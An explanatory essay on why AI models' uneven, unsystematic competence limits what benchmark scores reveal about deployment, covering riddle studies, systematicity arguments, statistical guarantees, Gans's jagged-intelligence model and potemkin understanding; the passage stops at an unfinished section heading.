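# How unsystematic competence in AI models limits what benchmark results say about deployment

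## What systematic and unsystematic competence are

Unsystematic competence is skill that covers some combinations of familiar elements and not others, in a pattern that no simple rule captures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, often show it when they answer riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on thirty riddles and on a near copy of each with the trick removed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on the riddles and 30.1% on the copies. Across the nine models, about nine in ten of the errors on the copies came from looking for a trick that was no longer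 there.

On average, the models scored 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the copies, while a hundred people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the copies. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models had probably seen the riddles in training, while the researchers dropped trials in which a participant already knew the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% over riddles and copies together. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before answering and probably helps. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 classic puzzles in 149 ways. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% of the altered versions, against 30% for GPT-4o, which answers directly, though the two models differ in other ways too. Even o3's score was far below the near-perfect scores that leading models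 of the time earned on the originals.

A tester who had only the riddles would have seen a score of 98.8% and thought well of the model, but that score alone would not show how the model does on other kinds of tasks. This matters because most public claims about AI ability rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a single question or task, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, contains more than eight thousand school-level math word problems. Deployment is a model's use on real tasks, whose mix and wording the tester does not control. Testers can use statistics to generalize to new items from the same source as the tested ones, but users bring tasks from elsewhere. To draw conclusions about deployment from a benchmark, the tester must also assume that whatever can do the benchmark's items can also do related ones.

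### The argument from systematicity

Competence is systematic when a person or model that can handle one combination of elements can also handle related recombinations. A recombination is a task that arranges familiar elements or skills in a way the person or model has not faced in a test. People's competence in their native language is so reliably systematic that a famous argument starts from it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John".

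Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveller could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is learned separately. They granted that vocabulary does work this way, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Their claim was about grammar and the thoughts it expresses.

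To explain this pattern, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must have representations with parts. If a mind builds its representation of "John saw Mary" from two names and a relation, each in its slot, then whatever lets it build that representation also lets it build the one for "Mary saw John". If it instead stored each sentence as an unanalysed whole, understanding one would have no more to do with understanding the other than understanding "rabbit" has to do with understanding "tree". They were arguing against the connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units and let experience adjust the strength of the connections. Such a network does not require separate parts for John, Mary and seeing. It could therefore be what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a punctate mind, a set of unrelated abilities that may include understanding one sentence of the pair but not the other. An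 animal with such a mind might learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals are generally not like that.

Systematicity holds only where the parts keep their meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves gave idioms as the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help someone understand "kicked the bucket". Many researchers also reject their conclusion that the mind cannot be a network at the level psychologists study. The more modest point, that systematicity is hard to get from a network, has lasted better, and it matters for today's language models because they are networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) notes that even Paul Smolensky, a leading opponent, accepted that a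 system of rules and symbols is systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes real ingenuity.

### Behaving systematically and having a reason to

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, but they wanted an explanation of why it would. To illustrate this, Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "saw", then bRa means "Mary saw John". The easiest way to build a speaker of this language is with a lookup table of four entries. If the table is complete, the speaker's behavior is perfect. But nothing about a lookup table explains why it has all four entries, since someone could delete bRa and the other three would work as before. Analyzing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain it, because the same rule yields all four.

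A table without a rule leaves a cognitive scientist without an explanation and a tester without assurance about the entries not yet checked. Suppose that whoever compiled the table got each entry right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. If a tester checks three entries and finds them all correct, the chance that the fourth is correct is still 0.8. If one faultless rule had produced all the answers, the fourth would be certain to be correct. A tester who starts at even odds between the rule and the table would, after three correct answers, put the chance that the fourth is correct at about 0.93. The increase over 0.8 comes entirely from the tester's belief that the speaker uses the rule, which the three answers have raised to odds of roughly two to one. A tester starts out almost sure that a human speaker uses the rule, but it is unclear what odds to start from with a language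 model.

A tester can check all four sentences without knowing the mechanism, but checking everything quickly becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. SCAN, an artificial language for testing networks, turns thirteen words into 20,910 commands, and real tasks combine far more than thirteen elements. Rules don't guarantee systematic competence either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that an engineer could design a symbolic system to allow only a in the first slot, which would block bRa. But the engineer would have to add that restriction on purpose, whereas a table has a gap whenever an entry is left out.

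Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that machine-learning researchers often conflate systematic behavior with systematic representations by testing behavior and then claiming to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. (Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same criticism of a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023.) Vegner and colleagues want researchers to also examine the representations inside the network that produce the answers. They also use Hadley's 1994 scale to separate easy recombinations from hard ones. A weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences as long as every word is in a grammatical position it occupied somewhere in training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses. Passing a test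 of weak systematicity is little evidence that a model is strongly systematic.

### Rules of thumb and the word "jagged"

An unsystematic network is better pictured as a large collection of learned rules of thumb than as a lookup table, because trained networks get many new items right. Training changes a network so that it does better on its examples, and any feature that tends to accompany the right answer can help. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions. That rule helps on pictures like those in the training set, but it would not help in a clinic that measures every lesion.

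Item-specific skill is success that depends on features of a particular item and does not carry over to other items that need the same abilities. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest, the models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the copy (0.76). "If it looks like a riddle, look for a trick" is a sensible rule for nearly every riddle on the internet. The models did not follow it blindly, since they used trick interpretations on about half of the copies and 83% of the riddles. A large set of such rules can cover most of a subject, and a test that stays within the part they cover will not distinguish them from a general grasp of the subject. Failures occur where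 no rule applies, or where an item looks familiar and triggers the wrong rule.

Newer models have gaps too. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in mazes without telling them how the objects worked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of 100 attempts between them, and neither solved any of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate. Models did better with keys and doors, and one of three other models in the study completed a sequence of key, door, second key and second door. Operating a switch takes about as many actions as using a key, and in 38 of 105 attempts those three models had stood on a working switch, one action away from opening the gate. The researchers attribute the difference to familiarity. A key has the same color as its door, while nothing on the screen links a switch to a distant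 gate. Success with keys was therefore a poor predictor of success with switches, although a person might well describe both tasks as "work out what opens the barrier".

This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates Karpathy's post to July 2024 and finds an earlier use of "jagged". In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks within AI's abilities and others that seem just as difficult beyond them. Mollick pointed to that paper within minutes of Karpathy's post, and Karpathy said he might have come across it.

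Jaggedness and unsystematic competence overlap but are not the same. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of jaggedness. The calculation for each task subtracts the human average from the model's score, divides by the human standard deviation, and caps the result at plus or minus three. The index is the standard deviation of these figures across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert level on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had an index of 0.91. Morris and colleagues stress that two tasks are only an illustration. Each figure is already an average over many items, so a model could have an index of zero and still, within every task, solve some items and fail near-copies of them. Conversely,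 a model that is excellent at mathematics and very poor at visual puzzles could be entirely systematic in its mathematics.

### Overestimating and underestimating a model

When skill is patchy, one mistake a tester can make is to see a success and infer a skill that is missing elsewhere. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an example from a set of small games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, even though its written reasoning wrongly treated a click as a way to teleport the character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, which was how the game actually worked, and Claude never recovered. Psychologists have met the same problem in animal research. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mixed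 one. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal grasped "same" and "different", until others found that some animals were responding only to how much variety each set contained.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failure that a skill is missing when it is present elsewhere. A child who does not search for a hidden toy may not know that it still exists, or may be bored. A tester who had only the copies of the riddles might decide that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot count three days on from Friday, which would be a worse mistake than trusting its score on the originals. The maze results need the same caution. In a trial run on fifteen other mazes, three models solved 27 of 45 attempts when given a written description of the current state along with the picture, and 5 of 45 with the picture alone. The researchers then used pictures alone in the main test because they wanted to know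 whether models could work out the effects of an action by comparing images. The result of zero out of 35 on switches therefore applies only to that condition, and does not show how the same models would do with a written description.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model depends on what the test is for. A firm choosing a model to handle insurance claims is most at risk from overestimating it. Underestimation becomes the greater concern in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An underestimate there may lead to a dangerous system being released to the public. Evaluators try to guard against this through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training to bring out a model's best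 performance.

Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracks only general ability may miss a sudden spike in one area. They add that a complex attack rarely depends on a single narrow skill, since it requires reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together. Because the attack recombines these skills, testing each one separately can mislead either way. A model might pass every test and be unable to combine the skills, or fail a poorly designed test of one skill and still carry out the attack by a route the evaluators never tried.

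## Theory: what a test score guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Testers have one firm statistical guarantee, which holds even for a model whose skill follows no rule. If a tester draws items at random from a large source, such as an exam board's archive, and a model gets 90% of them right, it will get close to 90% of new items right, as long as they are drawn from the same source in the same way. This is the hold-out guarantee, named after the practice of holding some data out of training to use as a test.

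How close a score is likely to be to the model's true average depends mainly on the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the model's true average over that population. For items that are either right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A model that scores 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of just under one percentage point. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) uses concentration bounds, which limit the chance of a large error. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to any model and any source of items. It implies that with 1,000 items, the chance that the score is more than 4.3 percentage points off is below 5%.

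The guarantee does not depend on how the model gets its answers. A lookup table with a tenth of its entries wrong would score about 90% on one random sample of its entries and about 90% on the next. But the guarantee covers only the average. The score does not show which entries are wrong, and a user who repeatedly looks up one of them will get a wrong answer every time.

### What the guarantee depends on

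The model must be independent of the test items, meaning that neither its training nor its developers' choices have adapted to them. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger of such adaptation with a cartoon in which anyone who tests enough colors of jelly bean for a link with acne will eventually find one that passes by luck. Similarly, a developer who tests many versions of a model on one benchmark and keeps the best one may be choosing a version that scored well by luck.

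Training on the test items is a more direct problem. *LeakScale* (2026) compared pairs of models fine-tuned on equally large training sets, each containing the coding tasks that the other lacked. Training on a task raised accuracy on one reworded version of it by 6.3 points on average, and on another by 4.1 points. Deleting word-for-word copies from the training data would therefore not fully restore independence. Repeated use of a test set seems to have done less harm than it could have. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), when researchers built a new test set for an old benchmark, the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

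The other condition is that new items come from the same source, and it is easy to break without noticing. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning data, describes a collection of handwritten digits released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. If a program had learned from the employees' digits, its score on more digits by employees would not have guaranteed its accuracy on the students' digits. The researchers who turned the collection into MNIST, a standard benchmark, mixed the two groups before splitting the data again. An MNIST score therefore applies to that mixture, and the guarantee does not extend to anyone else's handwriting.

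### When deployment has a different mix of tasks

Deployment usually breaks the same-source condition, because users bring tasks in different proportions from the benchmark's. For example, two models could both score 90% on a benchmark with ten equally common types of task. The even model gets 90% on every type, while the patchy model gets 100% on nine types and 0% on the tenth. If the tenth type makes up half of the tasks in deployment and the other nine share the rest, the even model still scores 90%, but the patchy model scores 50%.

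This calculation, called reweighting, multiplies the score on each type by that type's share of deployment and adds up the results. If no type is more than five times as common in deployment as on the benchmark, the failure rate can grow at most fivefold, because each type's contribution to it grows at most fivefold. In the example, the tenth type goes from a tenth of the tasks to half, so a failure rate of 10% can rise to at most 50%, as the patchy model's does. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents a method that can correct for a difference between test tasks and deployment tasks only if the tester knows the ratio between the two mixes and that ratio has an upper limit.

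Real models are uneven enough for the mix of questions to matter. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites an analysis of models descended from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items clearly favored one family, even among models with the same total score. On two of the benchmarks, where the families were nearly tied, choosing questions by two features that predicted the favored family put either family ahead by six to eleven points. Large differences between models are less sensitive to the choice of questions. In another analysis the paper cites, choosing items on which the families differed least changed the order of near-tied models but left the overall ranking much the same.

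Reweighting cannot help with a task type that the benchmark leaves out, because that type has no score to reweight. Such omissions are common. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes how Zora Z. Wang and colleagues matched the tasks in benchmarks for AI agents to statistics on US jobs. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, the benchmarks concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which cover less than 5% of US employment. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* found no major benchmark for two of the most common uses of AI, reviewing work and structuring data. An omission does not always mislead. When researchers tested models on the cases that one drug discovery benchmark excludes, every model did worse, but the two trained models stayed in the same order.

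Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the model's chance of success on a given input stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without fresh labels commonly make this assumption. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows what happens when it fails, using a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 75%. Reweighting brought precision back to 94%, though the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the researchers instead changed which answers were right and kept the mix of requests the same, reweighting had no change in the mix to correct. Fresh labels restored precision after a small change, though the system again gave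 up roughly half of its answers. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

A tester can also compare mixes by difficulty instead of by type. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures how far the difficulty of a benchmark's items would have to shift to match the difficulty of the tasks in the intended use. The smaller this distance, the less the gap between two models' scores can change from the benchmark to the intended use. If the distance is small enough relative to that gap, the model that scores higher on the benchmark also does better in use. This result treats success as a function of difficulty, so it guarantees little when a model passes one item and fails another of equal difficulty.

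### Variation between contexts

A tester often wants to know how a model will do somewhere nobody has tested it, such as a new company's codebase. Psychologists faced a similar problem with exams and ratings of people, and Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory to deal with it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that researchers use the theory to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The analyst treats the tested conditions as a sample and estimates how much each kind of condition adds to the variation in scores.

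Suppose that a model's success rate varies between contexts, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that always succeeds in four contexts out of five, and half the time in the fifth, fits these figures exactly. The tester samples 50 contexts and uses 20 items in each, for a total of 1,000. The uncertainty in the average score has two sources:

- Differences between contexts contribute a variance of 0.2²/50, or 0.0008.
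- Luck on individual items contributes 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, where 0.05 is the average variance of a single item within a context.

The total is 0.00085, and its square root is 0.029, so the tester knows the mean to about 3 points. But the success rate in one new context typically differs from the mean by about 20 points, and estimating the mean more precisely will not reduce that difference. For the model in the example, the rate will be either 10 points above the mean or 40 points below it.

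Adding items per context would barely help, since even an unlimited number in each of the 50 contexts would reduce the uncertainty about the mean only from 2.9 points to 2.8. Spreading the same 1,000 items over 1,000 contexts would reduce it to about 1 point, but the 20-point uncertainty about a new context would remain. Reducing that uncertainty requires testing in the new context itself, where a few items can be very informative. If the model in the example gets five items in a row right in the new context, the odds that it always succeeds there rise from 4:1 to 128:1.

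A tester who ignored contexts and treated the 1,000 items as independent would report a standard error of about 1 point, a third of the correct figure. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of items per context and ρ is the correlation between items in the same context. Here ρ is 0.44 and the design effect is 9.4, so the 1,000 items estimate the mean as precisely as 106 independent items would.

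Miller found an equally large effect in tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error tripled once Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage. By the design-effect formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, close to the figure in the example. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the standard error grew by only a tenth, partly because RACE-H has about three questions per passage instead of sixteen, and partly because the implied correlation is only about 0.1. How much contexts matter therefore has to be measured.

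Some benchmarks draw their tasks from very few contexts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that its tasks come from only 12 code repositories. If success varied between repositories by the same 20 points, the estimated mean for repositories in general would be uncertain by about 6 points, even with unlimited tasks from those 12. The usual correction for shared contexts also tends to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 contexts.

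Dividing tasks into subject areas may not capture the variation either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models could predict outcomes in various datasets without training examples. In many datasets, the models did worse than guessing on some prediction tasks and very well on others, so checking a few tasks in a domain gave little confidence about the rest. Part of the spread arose because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Other conditions may matter much less. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three prompt styles as a sample of those people commonly use, and found that the choice of prompt accounted for little of the variation.

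Repeating runs is the check that takes the least effort and is easiest to overrate. If a model gives the same answers every time to the same prompt, the tester has learned that the results generalize to more runs of that prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that an effect specific to one prompt and model stays the same across runs, so consistency between runs cannot reveal that the effect is specific to them.

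### Counting recombinations

Contexts at least come one at a time, whereas the number of ways to combine skills grows so fast that a test can include only a small fraction of them. Suppose that a model has 20 skills, such as summarizing, translating and checking arithmetic, and that a task uses three of them in a particular order. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such tasks, so a benchmark of 500 items can cover at most about 7% of them. With four skills per task there are 116,280 possibilities, and 500 items cover less than half of one percent. (Exams for people get by with few items partly because they can use keystone sets, questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept.)

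The hold-out guarantee still applies to combinations of skills if the tester draws them at random. If a model passes 500 random triples of skills, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 0.6% of all triples. That is a strong result about the average, but the model could still fail about 41 triples, and the result doesn't show which ones. Likewise, a model that fails all 500 could still succeed on up to 41 triples, and those few successes could be what matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

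How much the tested 7% reveals about any particular untested triple depends on how systematic the model is, which cannot be determined from the count. Without testing every combination, Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The method works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler who believes that this probability has fallen below a chosen threshold. The gambler loses money when a session contains a new kind of failure and gains money when it does not. The tester can stop once the winnings are large enough, and can check them as often as desired without weakening the guarantee.

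In a trial on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, at most about a fifth of the sessions contained a failure, and the failures fell into 538 kinds. The procedure needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. It depends on how often new failures turn up, not directly on the number of possible combinations. But its guarantee covers only sessions like the tested ones, or sessions whose mix of tasks differs from the tested mix in a known way.

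### Gans's model of uneven coverage

So far, we have assumed that performance varies between contexts. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, derives this variation from a simple model of what an AI knows. He represents each task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks, so neighboring tasks tend to have similar answers.

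The AI has the correct answers at points scattered at random along the line. There are λ of these points per unit of length on average, so the average gap is 1/λ. For a task in a gap, the AI's best estimate interpolates linearly between the answers at the two ends. If the task is a distance a from one end and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at the ends and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/6.

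A user's task can fall anywhere on the line, so it is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the walker's average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If anything over 6 meters is too dangerous, the engineer's average makes the bridge look safe even though the walker's average is over the limit.

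The effect is stronger when the known points are random, because the gaps then vary more. The average length of the gap around a random task is the average squared gap divided by the average gap. For random points, that is (2/λ²)/(1/λ) = 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. Dividing by six gives the expected error on a random task, 1/(3λ). A benchmark that weights every gap equally would instead give an expected error of 1/(6λ), half of what users would see on average.

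In this model, making an AI larger or training it on more data increases λ. Doubling the density of supports on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. With random points, doubling λ halves both expected errors, so users' error is still twice the benchmark's. Gans takes this to explain why surprising failures persist as scores improve.

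That conclusion is about relative unevenness, but users usually care about absolute error. In Gans's model, the share of tasks that fall in gaps longer than some fixed length g is e^(−λg)(1 + λg). For gaps longer than 3, this share drops from about 20% when λ is 1 to less than 2% when λ is 2. An AI can therefore remain just as jagged in relative terms while the failures that matter to a given user become more than ten times rarer.

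The effect of new knowledge also depends on where it is added. On a stretch of bridge with one 2-meter span and one 8-meter span, a support in the middle of the long span cuts the experienced average from 6.8 meters to 3.6, while one in the middle of the short span cuts it only to 6.6. The ordinary average falls to 3.3 meters either way. A developer trying to improve a benchmark with equal weights would therefore have no reason to fill the largest gap first.

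Gans also considers AIs that can reason before answering. If reasoning works like a second, noisy estimate of the answer, it helps most in the long gaps and limits how large the error there can get. If reasoning instead reduces every error by the same proportion, performance is just as uneven as before.

### How far Gans's results carry over

The factor of two comes entirely from how the benchmark weights its items, so it disappears if the benchmark samples tasks as users do, which Gans recommends. He notes that Chatbot Arena, where users supply the prompts and vote on the answers, already comes closer to this than a fixed set of questions. No benchmark can give equal weight to each gap in an AI's knowledge, since nobody can see the gaps, but Gans has in mind suites such as BIG-bench, which averages over 204 tasks regardless of how often people need them. Such a suite is too optimistic only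 if the AI makes more errors on the tasks that make up more of users' work. The opposite is quite possible, because people probably write most about the things they most often ask about. Training data may therefore cover common requests best, and an average over many rare tasks would then make an AI look worse than its users find it.

Gans's working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) allows for deployment results that are either worse or better than the benchmark's. It compares the benchmark's mix of tasks with the mix in a particular workplace, and finds that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organization most uses the tasks that the system handles worst. In the reweighting example, the patchy model scores 50% where the tenth type makes up half the work, but 100% in a workplace that never needs it. A manager may therefore benefit from auditing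 the organization's own tasks before committing to a system.

The assumption that tasks lie on a line is harder to defend. Gans proves that, in the model, learning a new answer never makes the AI worse at any other task. Yet an AI that had memorized one of Fascendini and colleagues' riddles was less likely to solve its near copy. A copy that differs by a word or two should sit right beside the riddle on the line, where the error is smallest. One could place the copy far away instead, but then one would know the distance only from the AI's failure, and the distance would no longer predict anything.

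Interpolation on a line also differs from recombination. A task halfway between two known tasks resembles both, so knowing their answers helps. But when someone who can translate a contract and summarize a novel is asked to summarize a contract, the answer does not lie between the two they know. Success depends on whether they can separate the skill of summarizing from the novel and apply it to the contract. Gans extends the inspection paradox to spaces with more dimensions, where users spend more of their time in large empty regions than a count of the regions would suggest. The factor of two may not hold exactly there, and the extension still relies on a measure of which tasks are close together.

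In the working paper, Gans argues that providers should report performance by category, so that each organization can reweight the scores for its own use. This remedy does not depend on the line, and it would have exposed the patchy model immediately. It requires larger tests, because a benchmark of 500 items with 50 categories has only ten items in each, and a score of 90% on ten items has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points. Categories also have to be narrow enough that a model's success does not depend on which items in the category it is given. A "short puzzles" category would include both the riddles and their copies, and a model's score on it would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

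## Exams designed for people, applied to models

A good exam can show that a person understands a subject, even though it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) explains why with the example of a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Every haiku this student writes will be wrong in the same way, so almost any of them will reveal the mistake. People misunderstand haiku in only a few of the countless possible ways, so a teacher can choose questions that catch those few.

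Many benchmarks for language models take their questions from exams for people, such as Advanced Placement tests and medical exams. A model that passes has avoided the misunderstandings that people tend to have. If models can also misunderstand a subject in ways that people do not, the exam may miss those misunderstandings because nobody designed it to detect them.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

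Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations people can hold, and F_l is the set language models can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that a person can classify correctly only if they understand the concept. That is, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

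For example, suppose that a teacher has ten poems, which can be sorted into haiku and other poems in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Suppose also that people only ever hold one of three views: the correct one, the mistaken view that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, and the mistaken view that any three-line poem is a haiku. If one of the ten poems has lines of five, eight and five syllables, the teacher needs to ask only about that poem, because only someone with the correct view will reject it. That single poem is a keystone set. However, a model might reject that poem and also reject a genuine haiku because it mentions a train. If models could hold any of the 1,024 views, the teacher would have to ask about all ten poems, just as a tester has to check every entry in a lookup table.

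A keystone set is a minimal set of questions about a concept that a person can answer correctly only by understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are a valid test of models if the possible interpretations of a concept are the same for models (F_l) as for people (F_h). A weaker condition would be enough, since the test fails only if F_l contains a wrong interpretation that yields the right answer to every keystone question. They say a model with such an interpretation has potemkin understanding, after the villages that were façades with nothing behind them. Each question about the concept that the model then gets wrong is a potemkin.

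Potemkins undermine the inference that a model that passes an exam can also do the other things a person who passed it could do. The hold-out guarantee still covers new questions from the same exam.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 game theory ideas such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

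The researchers then tested whether a model could apply the concepts it had correctly defined. For classification, the model had to judge whether an example was an instance of the concept. For generation, it had to produce an example under extra constraints, such as including a particular word. For editing, it had to change an example into an instance of the concept or into something that was no longer one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce the rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognized that its own words did not rhyme.

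The failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled this rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. If a model either answers correctly or guesses at random between two options, a 28% error rate implies that it guesses on about 55% of the examples.

These averages hide large differences between subjects. The table shows the share of wrong answers after a correct definition, without the doubling, averaged over the seven models.

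| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some failures probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than a misunderstanding of the concept. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong at the first attempt. The examples of psychological biases that models had to classify came from Reddit posts, and the correct answer was whichever one at least two of three psychologists had chosen, so a model could lose points on posts that divided the experts.

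A single definition is also a very small exam, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further questions correctly, and found that larger keystone sets improved the results only modestly. This standard is demanding, since a model that gets each question right nine times out of ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Still, if the early questions had been real keystones for these models, passing more of them should have improved the results much more.

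### Models as their own graders

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automated procedure that needs no human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. A model that answers correctly then writes and answers five related questions. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all the answers in separate queries, and the researchers count a potemkin whenever a grade differs from the expected one. In one example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but it marked that answer wrong when grading it.

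Across nine models, the rate was 0.62. This rate is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. The researchers call it a lower bound on the true rate, because a model that rejects its own answer must be wrong about either the answer or the grade, and wrong answers that the model accepts are not counted. But this argument covers mistakes of every kind, and missing a subtle error in an answer is weak evidence of misunderstanding the concept. A model that approved every answer would have a rate of 1, the same as guessing, even if it had answered every question correctly. The rate is therefore better evidence of how well these models checked their own work than of how many concepts they misunderstood.

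A simpler check gave lower figures. Each model produced examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an instance. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so only about 2% of the time. These contradictions are also a difficulty for the framework, because a model that changes its verdict between queries does not have a single interpretation f.

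### Whether the gap is peculiar to models

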